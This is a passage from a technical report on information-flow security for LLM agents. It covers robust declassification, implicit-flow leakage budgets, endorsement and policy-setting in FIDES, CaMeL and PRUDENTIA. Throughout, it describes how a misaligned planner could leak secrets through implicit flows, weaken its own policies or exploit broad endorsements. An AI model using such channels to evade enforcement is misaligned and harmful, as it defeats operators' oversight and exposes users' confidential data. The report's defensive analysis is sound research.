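The third policy has a respectable theory behind it. Researchers on information flow long took noninterference as their standard of security, which for confidentiality means that secret data has no effect at all on what outsiders can see. Almost no useful system meets it. A login page, for example, reveals whether a guessed password was right. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, studied a weaker condition. A system may release secrets, but an attacker must not be able to affect whether it releases them or which ones it releases. They illustrate it with a one-line program:

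```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here `z` is secret, `y` is public, and the program copies `z` into `y` when `x` is true. An attacker can control whether the release happens by changing `x`, or which secret is released by copying a different one into `z`. The release is robust only if the attacker can do neither, so both the decision to release and the data released must have high integrity.

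The formal definition treats a program as trusted code with holes in it, written c[•], where an attacker may insert code of its own. Let M₁ and M₂ be two states of the computer's memory. Leaving aside programs that never finish, c[•] is robust if the following holds for every M₁ and M₂ and for any two attacks a and a′:

if c[a] looks the same to the attacker when run on M₁ and on M₂, then so does c[a′].

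If one attack can't distinguish two secrets, no other attack can, so an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches.

In an agent, the planner's decisions correspond to the trusted code, and untrusted emails and web pages fill the holes. The trusted-action rule keeps those emails and pages from influencing a release. Costa and colleagues therefore describe the rule as a form of robust declassification. They reason that breaches of the permitted-flow rule "happen only in trusted context and can be assumed to be intentional".

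With a misaligned planner, robustness still guarantees that no outsider influenced a release, but not that the user intended it. Suppose the planner emails the salary file to Mallory in every session, whatever the incoming emails contain. If M₁ and M₂ hold different salaries, Mallory sees different figures under every attack, so the "if" part of the definition is never satisfied and the condition holds automatically. If the salaries are the same, Mallory sees the same email under every attack, so the condition holds again. The release is therefore robust, even though the user never intended it.

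As Myers and colleagues explain it, robustness lets an auditor check only whether the program releases the right information when the attacker does nothing, instead of considering every possible attack. For an ordinary program, the auditor can do this by reading the code. In an agent, a language model decides what to release as it runs, and nobody can read those decisions off its weights in advance. The trusted-action rule doesn't establish that those decisions are right, so Costa and colleagues rely on their assumption of intent.

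The theory also requires that the attacker's code, which fills the holes, contain no `declassify` command. Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, explain that if an attacker could declassify secrets directly, "the game is already over". Under a policy that accepts either rule, a misaligned planner can do this, because any email it sends from a trusted context counts as an authorised release.

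### Adding the planner to the list of possible writers

FIDES already contains most of what a repair needs. As an alternative to the two levels "trusted" and "untrusted", Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label that lists everyone who might have written the data. The join of two such labels is the union of the sets, because anything derived from two sources may show the influence of either one's writers:

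{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

In their version the members are users. The derivation below, which is this report's own, adds the planner as one more possible writer.

Write W(x) for the set of possible writers of x. At the start of a session, the context contains the developer's instructions and the user's request, so W(context) = {developer, user}. FIDES would give the planner's first call the same set. The repair adds the planner to the writers of everything it produces:

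W(call) = W(context) ∪ {planner} = {developer, user, planner}

In terms of sets, the trusted-action rule is that the enforcement layer allows a call if W(call) ⊆ V, where V is the set of sources the operator accepts for that tool. With V = {developer, user}, every call the planner makes fails, because the planner is in W(call) but not in V. Such a call can pass only after an endorsement, in which an authorised approver examines it and removes the planner from its writers.

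The next table uses the salary file again, with the email tool under the policy that allows a call if either rule allows it. The permitted-flow rule refuses all three calls, as before, so each call goes through only if the trusted-action rule allows it.

| Case | Possible writers of the decision | Verdict at first | If an approver vouches for the planner's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked planner, to Mallory | developer, user, planner, Mallory | Refuse | Refuse, because Mallory is still a writer |
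| Misaligned planner, to Mallory | developer, user, planner | Refuse | Allow, so the approver must decline |
| Benign planner, to Dana | developer, user, planner | Refuse | Allow |

The misaligned planner can no longer release the file on its own. The second and third rows still have identical labels, but someone else must now approve each call before it reaches the email tool, and that approver can compare the call with what the user asked for.

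Two levels would have been enough to stop the planner, but sets let an approver clear one party's influence without clearing another's, as in the first row. With only two levels, an approver who endorsed the planner's decision would also clear Mallory's influence. An operator can also choose a different V for each tool. Including the planner in V restores the original trusted-action rule, which may be acceptable for calendar entries, but leaving it out makes sense for payments.

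The repair works only if it checks for the planner's influence no matter who receives the data. Chong and Myers wrote their version of robustness for systems in which several parties distrust one another and any of them might be the attacker. In simplified form, it requires that anyone who gains access to data through a release must not have influenced the data or the decision to release it. In the salary file example, this condition allows the release to Mallory even when the planner is listed as a writer, because Mallory is the only new reader and is not among the writers {developer, user, planner}. The planner influenced the decision, but the condition doesn't block the release on that basis because the planner gained no access.

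The test works if the planner and Mallory count as one attacker. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines an attacker as any set of colluding parties, with the combined powers of its members. The pair influenced the decision through the planner and gained access through Mallory, so the release is no longer robust, even if the two were never in contact. The test W(call) ⊆ V gives the same result without anyone having to guess who is working with whom.

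### What an approver can safely endorse

The repaired design depends on endorsement at every consequential step, but *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) notes that earlier definitions of robust declassification forbid endorsement altogether.

Myers and colleagues had already proposed a relaxed condition, called qualified robustness, for programs that endorse data. It treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything, and allows the attacker only the influence that choosing that value would give. Chong and Myers give the example of a shop where a customer pays a fee and picks one of two files to download. The shop is willing to release either file, so the customer's choice does no harm. An email's recipient is different, because almost every possible value would be wrong. An approver who endorses the planner's choice of recipient therefore has to check the address.

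Even looking at a value may not be enough if it contains secrets that its author could not see. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction in which Alice and Bob each send a secret bid to an auctioneer they both trust. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the labels let him submit "Alice's bid plus one", which the system computes without showing him the number. The auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's bid, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Changing data based on secrets one cannot read is called mauling, a term from cryptography. Transparent endorsement prevents this by allowing a value to be endorsed only if the people who supplied it could have read it. Nonmalleable information flow combines this condition with robust declassification.

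A planner in FIDES is in much the same position as Bob, because it directs operations on variables that it cannot read. The application to agents is this report's own. Suppose the planner has the worker turn the salary file into notes for the budget meeting, and then asks for approval to send the notes to Mallory. The planner shaped the notes through its instructions to the worker, but they draw on figures it never saw. Endorsing them would repeat the auctioneer's mistake. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that in their language, data that is both secret and open to an attacker's influence stays that way through any sequence of endorsements and releases.

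The planner wrote the file name, the recipient's address and the instructions to the worker from material it could read, so endorsing these choices is transparent. An approver should therefore endorse them before the enforcement layer fetches the file. The layer can then fetch and release the stored original, which the planner had no part in writing.

The argument holds only if the planner has not read the salary file. If it has, the theory treats the planner and Mallory together as already knowing the salaries, so robustness does not protect them. FIDES can hide confidential results from the planner, but in their experiments Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted results, so a trusted salary file would have gone into the planner's context. The permitted-flow rule would then be the main safeguard, since anything the planner wrote afterwards would carry the reader label {user, HR}.

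Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give these conditions a common form. A program is secure in a given sense if, for every real attacker, there is a weaker, "ideal" attacker who would produce the same behaviour:

for every A_real there is an A_ideal such that [p | A_real] ≈ [p | A_ideal]

Here [p | A] stands for everything that happens when program p runs alongside attacker A, including what A learns and passes on. If the two sides match, the real attacker gained nothing from its extra powers. Each condition corresponds to a different ideal attacker.

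| Condition | Can the ideal attacker change untrusted data? | Can it read public data as the program runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Yes, but only to values it supplies itself | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes, but only to values it supplies itself | Yes |

Their main theorem concerns programs that pass a set of compile-time label checks. Any attacker against such a program is equivalent to one who can only supply the values the program endorses and read the values it declassifies. They proved this in Rocq, a proof-checking system. If the theorem carried over to agents with the planner as the attacker, reviewers would need to examine only the endorsements and declassifications, rather than everything the planner did.

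Nobody has proved such a theorem for an agent. Kanniwadi and Myers check programs written in a small language before they run, whereas FIDES assigns labels during the run and tracks only direct copying. Kanniwadi and Myers's definition also excludes any output the attacker controls. If the planner is the attacker, its final answer to the user is such an output, so even a perfect version of the theorem would not guarantee that the answer is true.

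### Why consequential actions have to wait

Under the repaired labels, the agent can still read files and make other harmless calls without approval, because neither rule restricts them. It can also send data to permitted readers without approval, because the permitted-flow rule is enough to allow that. Payments, deletions, changes to settings and releases to new readers are allowed only under the trusted-action rule. The planner is a possible writer of every such call, so each one needs an endorsement before it can run.

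Endorsing data in bulk does not solve the problem. Kolluri and colleagues describe a benign email containing ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential action. If the planner reads the email and its context becomes untrusted, the user has to approve ten calls. Their system lets the user endorse the email once instead, after which the planner can carry out all ten tasks on its own. This works because the email is the only source of untrusted influence. In the repaired design, the planner is itself a source. Endorsing the email removes its sender from the list of writers, but each new call adds the planner back, so the user still has to approve all ten calls. The exception would be a planner that commits to its whole plan in advance, as CaMeL's does, since an approver could then examine all ten calls together.

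Kolluri and colleagues had already chosen to require approval for each call that releases confidential data. They decided against letting the user declassify data in bulk, as with endorsement, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

The planner should not control the approval process either. In Kolluri and colleagues' system, the planner decides when to ask for an endorsement, which is sensible if the planner is trying to spare the user interruptions. Chong and Myers require the decision to endorse to have high integrity, so that an attacker cannot influence it. If the planner may be an attacker, the enforcement layer has to request the endorsement. It should also show the approver the actual call, with the real address and file name filled in. An explanation written by the planner would have the planner among its writers, so an approver who relied on it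 would be trusting the planner's account of its own call.

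## How much can a misaligned planner leak through its choice of actions?

Once a misaligned planner has read the salary file, the permitted-flow rule stops it from sending Mallory the figures or anything it writes about them. But it can still inform her through its choice among actions that the rule allows. Suppose the agent has already fetched eight public web pages into variables and can post any of them to the company's public news feed. The planner then reads the chief executive's salary and posts one page, which the rule allows because all eight pages are public. If Mallory knows which pay band each page stands for, she can learn the chief executive's band from the post.

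Butler Lampson posed the general question in a 1973 note on what he called the confinement problem. He asked how someone can run a program on private data and be sure that it passes the data to nobody else. He had in mind a service written by a stranger, but the question also applies when the untrusted program is an agent's planner.

### Two programs that reveal the same bit

King, Hicks and colleagues, in *Implicit Flows*, compare two short programs. `H` is a secret that is either true or false, and `L` is a public variable. The first program copies the secret:

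```
L := H
```

The second never copies it:

```
if H then L := true else L := false
```

After either program runs, `L` equals `H`, so anyone who can read `L` knows the secret. The first program assigns the secret to `L`, which is an explicit flow. Software that tracks labels catches it because `L` takes on the label of `H`. The second program contains an implicit flow, in which the secret determines which instruction runs. The values `true` and `false` are public constants, so software will mark `L` as public if it labels only the data. The planner's post to the news feed is also an implicit flow, with eight branches instead of two.

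### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Noninterference rules out both kinds of flow. Take two memories, m₁ and m₂, that agree on all public data but may hold different secrets. A program c satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair,

output of c on m₁ = output of c on m₂.

Both of the programs above fail, because `L` differs when `H` does.

FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, a property that covers only how data moves. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, defines it by separating a program's data from its control flow. For a simple programming language, the definition amounts to requiring that the assignments and outputs carried out in any run satisfy noninterference once the branches that led to them are discarded. The copying program fails this test, but the branching program passes because each run leaves only `L := true` or only `L := false`, and neither depends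 on the secret.

Some harmless programs satisfy noninterference but fail explicit secrecy, so explicit secrecy is not simply a weaker form of noninterference. One example program from Schoepe and colleagues prints the secret if the secret is zero and otherwise prints the number zero. It satisfies noninterference because its output is always zero. It fails explicit secrecy because, when the secret is zero, it executes the instruction "print the secret", which on its own would leak any other secret.

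Costa and colleagues considered noninterference for FIDES but rejected it as too restrictive, because the enforcement layer would have to forbid every tool call that might write something public after any call that might read a secret. They accept that the agent's decisions may reveal "limited information", and they leave timing out of their model.

The news feed shows what the stricter property would involve. King and colleagues describe the standard way to catch implicit flows, which is to keep a label for the program's current position. When the program branches on a secret, that label becomes secret, and the program may not write to anything public inside the branch. FIDES already keeps a similar label for the planner's context, but the permitted-flow rule compares the recipients R only with the readers of the data, S_data. A version that also covered the decision (a derivation of this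 report's own) would use the readers of the context, S_context:

S_context ⊔ S_data ⊑ R

After the planner has read the salary file, S_context is {user, HR}. The feed's audience is everyone, so the enforcement layer would refuse all eight posts. It would also refuse them if the planner were benign and ignored the salaries. For the rest of that session, the agent could not publish anything or write to anyone outside HR.

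### Malicious and nonmalicious code

Whether implicit flows are worth tracking depends on who wrote the program. In *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code*, Russo, Sabelfeld and Li (2009) argue that implicit flows are often harmless in nonmalicious code because nobody can use them to leak secrets efficiently. An ordinary programmer may occasionally branch on a secret, and each branch reveals a little of it. A malicious programmer can place such branches deliberately and repeat them until the whole secret has leaked. The paper concludes that defenders should track implicit flows in malicious code, and it proposes a lighter analysis for nonmalicious code.

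FlowDroid, a tool that scans Android apps for leaks of private data, originally tracked only explicit flows. *FlowDroid Now Supports Implicit Flows* (Eric, 2013) announced that the tool could also track implicit flows, to catch malware that disguises leaks as conditionals. For instance, an app can reveal the number 123 by sending the word "hello" 123 times.

This report applies Russo and colleagues' distinction between malicious and nonmalicious cases to agents. The planner writes the agent's program, whether it produces the code in advance or chooses one call at a time. If the planner is benign, outsiders can supply hostile data but don't decide where the program branches, so explicit secrecy is a reasonable standard. It also suits the threat model that Costa and colleagues state. If the planner may be misaligned, the malicious case applies, because a misaligned planner decides both what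 to branch on and what each branch does.

Evidence from ordinary software mostly supports the distinction. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe et al., 2019) examined 56 programs, each with at least one known security problem, and recorded which kinds of flow an analysis had to track to find it. In the 46 server-side programs, whose developers had made mistakes but meant no harm, tracking explicit flows was always enough. The other ten ran in the browser and could be malicious. Among these, the scripts that identified visitors by their fonts or browser extensions, and one that detected which sites a visitor had been to, leaked information only through implicit flows.

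Staicu and colleagues offer a second explanation for this result, which is just as relevant to agents. Browsers already block the direct routes. A script can't read an image from another site to find out whether a visitor is logged in there, so it measures the image's width instead. An enforcement layer that blocks explicit flows would give a misaligned planner the same reason to use implicit ones. Staicu and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because the possibly malicious programs were also the ones in browsers. They also don't present the 56 programs as a representative sample.

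King and colleagues analysed six Java implementations of login checks and cryptographic functions, all written by people trying to keep secrets safe. Of the 162 real leaks the analysis found, 145 were implicit. A single login attempt gives away very little, but repeated queries can be dangerous. In another of their examples, a function reports whether a secret number is greater than a number the caller supplies, and a caller who keeps asking can eventually work out the whole secret.

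The same experiment shows why developers seldom track implicit flows. The analysis also produced 725 false alarms, all of them involving implicit flows. In the JavaScript study, tracking implicit flows made the software mark far more data as sensitive and, for the browser scripts, more than doubled the number of operations it had to follow.

### Counting the bits

If implicit flows are too expensive to forbid, a defender can at least limit how much they carry. When an observer sees one choice among N possible actions, the choice can convey at most log₂ N bits. A run of k such choices has Nᵏ possible outcomes, so it conveys at most

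log₂(Nᵏ) = k × log₂ N bits.

If the planner chooses among eight permitted calls, each choice carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Leaking a 128-bit encryption key therefore takes at least 43 choices (128 ÷ 3 ≈ 42.7). The table, calculated for this report, repeats the calculation for other numbers of permitted calls and for a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values.

| Permitted calls at each step | Most bits per choice | Fewest choices to reveal a 128-bit key | Fewest choices to reveal a four-digit PIN |
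|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 | 14 |
| 8 | 3 | 43 | 5 |
| 64 | 6 | 22 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 13 | 2 |

These are worst cases, reached only if Mallory sees every choice and knows exactly what each one stands for. Even then, the channel is narrow for a long random key and useless for copying out a large file. But it could still leak a short secret. For example, whether a company plans to close an office is a single bit, so one choice between two harmless calls could reveal it.

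Even for a key, a defender shouldn't treat 42 choices as safe. Thirty choices could reveal 90 of the 128 bits, leaving 2³⁸ possible keys (about 275 billion), few enough for a computer to try them all. Leaked bits also add up across sessions if the secret stays the same. A misaligned planner limited to one visible choice per session would need at least 43 sessions to reveal the whole key, and a busy assistant might have that many in a week.

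The harder part of the calculation is deciding what N includes. Two calls to the same tool count as different choices if an observer can tell their arguments apart. A tool that books a meeting at any minute of the day therefore offers 1,440 choices, or about 10.5 bits, from the start time alone. The number of calls also matters. A planner that may make only one kind of call, up to 1,000 times, can still stop after any number from 0 to 1,000. That gives 1,001 outcomes, or nearly 10 bits, as in the "hello" example.

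Many analysis tools ignore what an observer learns from whether a program finishes, on the assumption that this reveals at most one bit. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues argue in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that it can reveal more. A count that leaves out stopping, timing or services shared with other programs therefore doesn't bound everything the planner could leak.

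### Giving the planner less to reveal

The planner can reveal through its choices only what its choices depend on. Either the planner must have learned something about the secret, or its plan must contain a branch that the secret decides. If at most b bits of the secret reach the planner or the plan's branches, then

leak through choices ≤ min(b, k × log₂ N).

A defender can reduce the second term by allowing fewer visible calls, but this quickly makes the agent less useful. Reducing b is often easier.

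The most effective method is to hide the secret completely. If the enforcement layer keeps the salary file in a variable and doesn't let the planner open it, b is zero and even a misaligned planner makes the same calls whatever the salaries are. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, would need to be changed to do this, because its planner may open a variable whenever it accepts the variable's label.

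Whether the agent can still do its job when confidential results are hidden from the planner depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would solve it whatever the data is. For example, the planner can send a colleague a summary of the three latest emails without ever seeing their text. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the planner can't choose the next call without knowing what the tasks are. An operator can hide every confidential result from the planner without making the agent any worse at data-independent tasks.

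The planner can still learn about values hidden from it through the enforcement layer's responses. For example, the layer might report how many files matched a search, or that it refused a call because of who may read a file. Any information the planner gains this way counts towards b.

A plan written in advance, as in CaMeL, limits the leak by fixing the paths a run can follow. If no branch or loop in the plan depends on the secret, every run makes the same calls, so the choice of calls reveals log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With b yes-or-no branches that depend on the secret, the run can follow at most 2ᵇ paths, so its choices reveal at most b bits. A loop can reveal more, because the number of times it runs may depend on the secret. Writing the plan in advance doesn't by itself keep out such branches and loops, since a misaligned planner could include them deliberately.

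Costa and colleagues' output types fall between hiding a secret and showing it. The planner can ask the worker for other forms of answer besides yes or no, and FIDES orders these forms by how much information they can hold:

yes/no ⊑ one of a fixed list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer holds one bit, a choice from a list of eight holds three, and free text has no limit. FIDES attaches an answer's type to its security label, so a policy can accept a confidential yes-or-no answer but refuse confidential text. Costa and colleagues note that small outputs are less useful both for leaking secrets and for carrying injected instructions.

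The types limit each answer, but not the total. In FIDES's ordering,

yes/no ⊔ yes/no = yes/no,

although two answers can hold two bits. (This observation is the report's own.) A planner could ask whether the salary is above £100,000, then whether it is above £150,000, and continue until it had the exact figure, just like the caller in King and colleagues' example. Every answer would have the smallest type. To enforce a real limit on b, the enforcement layer would have to keep a running count of the bits it had released about each secret, across sessions, and stop answering when the count reached the limit.

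### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Dongol's 2026 formal model includes the most precise results so far on implicit flows in the dual-LLM pattern, with proofs checked in the Isabelle/HOL proof system. Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent instead of requiring noninterference, because useful agents disclose some things on purpose. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same enforcement layer, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart, some input to the reference agent would also let the attacker tell them apart.

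In the main dual-LLM example, the plan reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, asks the worker to write a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. Dongol proves that without tags this agent leaks, because a corrupted worker can quote the notes in its reply. With CaMeL-style tags, the agent is secure however the worker behaves. The reply counts as private because the worker had access to the notes, so the enforcement layer never sends it. The layer also blocks honest replies, and the agent still leaks if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests.

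In a variation on this example, the plan contains an implicit flow: it branches on the worker's answer and sends the attacker a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. Both numbers are public constants, so every message passes the tag check. A corrupted worker can base its answer on what the notes say, and the attacker then learns one bit about them. Dongol proves that this agent is not relatively secure, although it satisfies explicit secrecy. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them, which should close this gap, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

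The model isn't designed to measure how many bits an agent leaks. Dongol describes a reference agent that takes a guess from the attacker and replies only whether it matches the secret, while an injection makes the real agent send the secret itself. The basic definition accepts the real agent because the attacker could also have used the reference agent to tell any two secrets apart, by guessing one of them. Yet the real agent reveals the whole secret in a single run, while the reference agent reveals one bit. A stricter version of the definition rejects the real agent. One of Dongol's attacker models also compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages, so it would miss a secret that an agent conveyed through the number of times it repeated "hello".

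All of these results take the plan as given, and Dongol explicitly places an untrusted planner outside the guarantee. The definition of relative security also depends on this assumption. Suppose a misaligned planner writes a plan that has the worker check whether the salary is above £100,000 and then posts one of two public pages depending on the answer. The reference agent runs the same plan and posts the same pages, so the real agent leaks no more than the reference agent and counts as relatively secure.

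Another of Dongol's theorems shows that if a plan by itself reveals no more than a given amount about the secrets, a relatively secure agent running that plan also reveals no more than that amount, whatever outsiders put in its email. This would still help with a misaligned planner if a defender could establish such a limit for its plan, because prompt injection could not raise the limit. The theorem doesn't supply the limit, so the defender would have to establish it some other way.

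## Who sets the rules and grants exceptions, and what does that cost?

Every limit on a misaligned planner depends on rules and labels that the planner did not write. The permitted-flow rule protects the salary file only if someone has correctly listed who may read it, and a cap on leaked bits holds only if someone other than the planner decides which calls the planner may make. In FIDES and CaMeL, developers and administrators set these rules and labels before the agent starts. They also have to decide what happens when a rule blocks something the user wants, and much of the downside of these designs comes from such cases.

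### What the planner must not control

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the policy and the labels as part of the trusted computing base, so a model that produces either one is also part of it. If that model is a misaligned planner, it can leak the salary file even when the enforcement layer works perfectly. If it writes the email tool's policy, it can allow every recipient. If it labels data, it can mark the file as readable by anyone, and the permitted-flow rule will let the file go to Mallory.

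A planner that chooses when to ask for an exception and what to ask about has a subtler kind of power, because a person still says yes or no. But that person decides only the questions the planner raises.

An instruction in the planner's prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", does not count as a rule either. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that a model can ignore it. Models can also gradually gain a role in setting the rules. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after an off-the-shelf detector finds no injected instructions in it, and they warn that relying on detectors and model decisions can weaken the guarantees. Such a detector looks for an outsider's instructions, so it would not reveal the planner's own aims.

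People make mistakes with rules too, especially when they have a different threat in mind. For their benchmark tests, Costa and colleagues assigned policies to 27 tools and put the file-sharing tool under the trusted-action rule alone, which would let a misaligned planner share the salary file with Mallory. Having many rules adds to the problem. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that a company with hundreds of tools, each with its own Python policy, will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits centrally. They recommend shared rules written in a policy language, because these are easier to test.

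### Turning a request into a policy

Fixed rules for each tool treat the email to Dana, the outside accountant, the same as the one to Mallory. A policy that distinguishes the two has to depend on the user's request, which is in ordinary language.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the ideal as mutual entailment, meaning that the user's words and the formal policy agree about which actions to allow in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the words are ambiguous. The paper divides the remaining work into three open problems, which this report illustrates with its own sample request, "Send Dana what she needs for the audit, but nothing sensitive."

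Grounding means defining terms such as "sensitive" and "what she needs" by reference to actual files, which someone has to do before any policy can use them. Checkability means being able to tell whether the policy matches the request. Even with agreed definitions, software can judge this only with some probability, and researchers don't yet know whether restricting the form of requests and policies would make that judgement reliable enough. Synthesis means writing the policy. A good procedure would come with a bound on how far its policy might depart from the request, and would update the policy as the task develops.

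Existing systems usually have a language model translate the request into a policy, and they don't validate the result. If that model is the planner, it can write a policy looser than the request and then comply with it fully.

Muruaga's system avoids this by requiring whoever starts the session to declare the task's permitted resources and types of action in advance. The model doesn't help write the declaration and can't widen it. To test the system without relying on the model's good behaviour, Muruaga inserted a harmful call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Checking calls against the declared task cut successful destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and successful manipulation of data from 90.5% to 12.1%. In two settings, the system's checks lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points. The harmful calls came from existing prompt-injection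 benchmarks. A misaligned planner could instead choose harmful calls that fit the declared task, and Muruaga states that the guarantee doesn't cover bad choices within the authorised scope.

### What flow rules cost in completed tasks

In 2025, Costa and colleagues measured how FIDES affects task completion on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with no attacks present. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The last column, calculated for this report, is the unweighted average of the four groups.

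| Agent | Model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Basic, no checks | o1 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| Basic, with checks | o1 | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
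| FIDES, with checks | o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Many of the failures are by design. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the planner's context untrusted, so the enforcement layer refuses the payment. Other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up its variable names, and o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled variables better.

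The labels probably make these results look better than they would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real administrator can't know which fields future attacks will use and would have to distrust more of them.

Newer figures vary widely. Girrens and Wang, whose system writes its plan first, reported in August 2026 that turning on flow rules cut completion on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs stopped at a flow check, usually because the plan passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input. But *Environment Steering* (2026) found that data-flow policies raised average task success on the same benchmark by 12.7% across five models. One possible reason is that injected text often distracts an unprotected agent from its task, as Kolluri and colleagues noticed on another benchmark.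 The policies in *Environment Steering* helped Kimi K2.5 less, which was already nearly perfect, because they blocked some safe actions.

### PRUDENTIA and the number of interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to flow rules. The figures for FIDES count only tasks the agent finishes without help, while the unprotected agent acts with no restrictions. In practice, a company would make a person approve the unprotected agent's consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore propose counting interruptions as well as completed tasks.

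Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that fail the policy and so need a person's decision. The human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, is the total over the tasks that the agent completes:

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), over completed tasks i

TCR@k is the task completion rate with at most k interruptions per task. For n tasks,

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n.

In a made-up example, an agent attempts five tasks. It completes four, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 interruptions, and fails the fifth. Its HITL load is 4, its TCR@0 is 40% (2/5), and its TCR@1 is 60% (3/5). Both measures assume no attack and a person who approves every request.

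PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, is designed to reduce this load. Its planner has access to the tools' policies and its context's label. Before opening a variable, the planner must record why it needs the contents and which calls it intends to make next. It can then open the variable and let its context become untrusted, or ask the user to endorse the contents so that the context stays trusted. It is instructed to ask for endorsement if it expects to make more than one consequential call afterwards, since one endorsement then replaces several approvals.

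The AgentDojo results below are for GPT-5, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Completed with unlimited help | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, a person approves every consequential call | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic with flow rules | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

The benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES, with a TCR@0 of 42.5% against 50.3% and about three times the load. PRUDENTIA also uses far more text, and an average banking task with GPT-4o cost 3.9 cents, against 0.4 cents for the basic agent with flow rules.

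In WASP, the other benchmark, an agent has to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain planted instructions. Across four models, attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, and never diverted PRUDENTIA. The basic agent averaged 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, while PRUDENTIA needed none and completed at least as many tasks in every comparison. These tasks suit PRUDENTIA unusually well, because the planner can comment or upvote without reading anything that strangers wrote.

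### One endorsement, ten actions

In Kolluri and colleagues' example, the user can endorse an email of ten tasks once instead of approving ten calls. That single endorsement would also give a misaligned planner considerable discretion. In this report's own version of the example, the email is an honest to-do list from a colleague, and one item says to pay the caterer. After the user endorses the email, the planner pays a different account, completes the other nine items correctly, and then deletes a folder in an eleventh call. The enforcement layer allows all eleven calls because the context is trusted. The user was right that the email was safe, but the endorsement didn't check whether the planner would follow it. If each call had needed approval, the user would have seen the actual account number and been asked about the deletion.

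A misaligned planner could have deleted the folder before it opened the email, so endorsement doesn't give it a new permission but does remove a check. In FIDES, once the planner reads untrusted text, its later consequential calls go to a person for approval. Endorsement lets the planner read the text without triggering that. The planner also decides whether to ask for an endorsement or accept the approvals. PRUDENTIA records the planner's reasons but does not check them, and in a sample run the planning tool only returns a thank-you and notes the plan.

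As Kolluri and colleagues stress, an enforcement layer outside the model uses the labels to trigger each request for user approval, so the planner can't skip an approval that the rules require. But the planner's earlier choices determine which labels the layer receives.

PRUDENTIA doesn't tie endorsement to a purpose, so the user's answer about one email covers every later call in the session, as long as the context stays trusted. A narrower kind of endorsement would help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes endorsement as treating selected data as trusted for a defined purpose.

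### Label explosion

Without exceptions, an agent that tracks labels cautiously gradually loses the ability to act, because its context's label can only become more restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, where everything ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

Better system design can slow the spread of sensitive labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that share work and keep everything they learn in memory. The simulation used randomly generated tasks and a rule that an agent takes on the strictest label it meets, but no language models. With five agents and 20 tool calls per task, four of them sensitive, routing all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls affected by a sensitive label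 by about five percentage points over an ideal layout. Adding direct links between agents reduced the spread, because fewer intermediaries picked up labels from messages they only passed on. Splitting the work among more agents also helped, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No layout prevented the spread entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need authorised ways to relax labels.

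Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output, for instance by removing one and seeing whether the model acts differently. That would avoid some unnecessary labels, but it would also put some trust back in the model, because the label would depend on how the model behaved during the test.

### How APPA lets work continue

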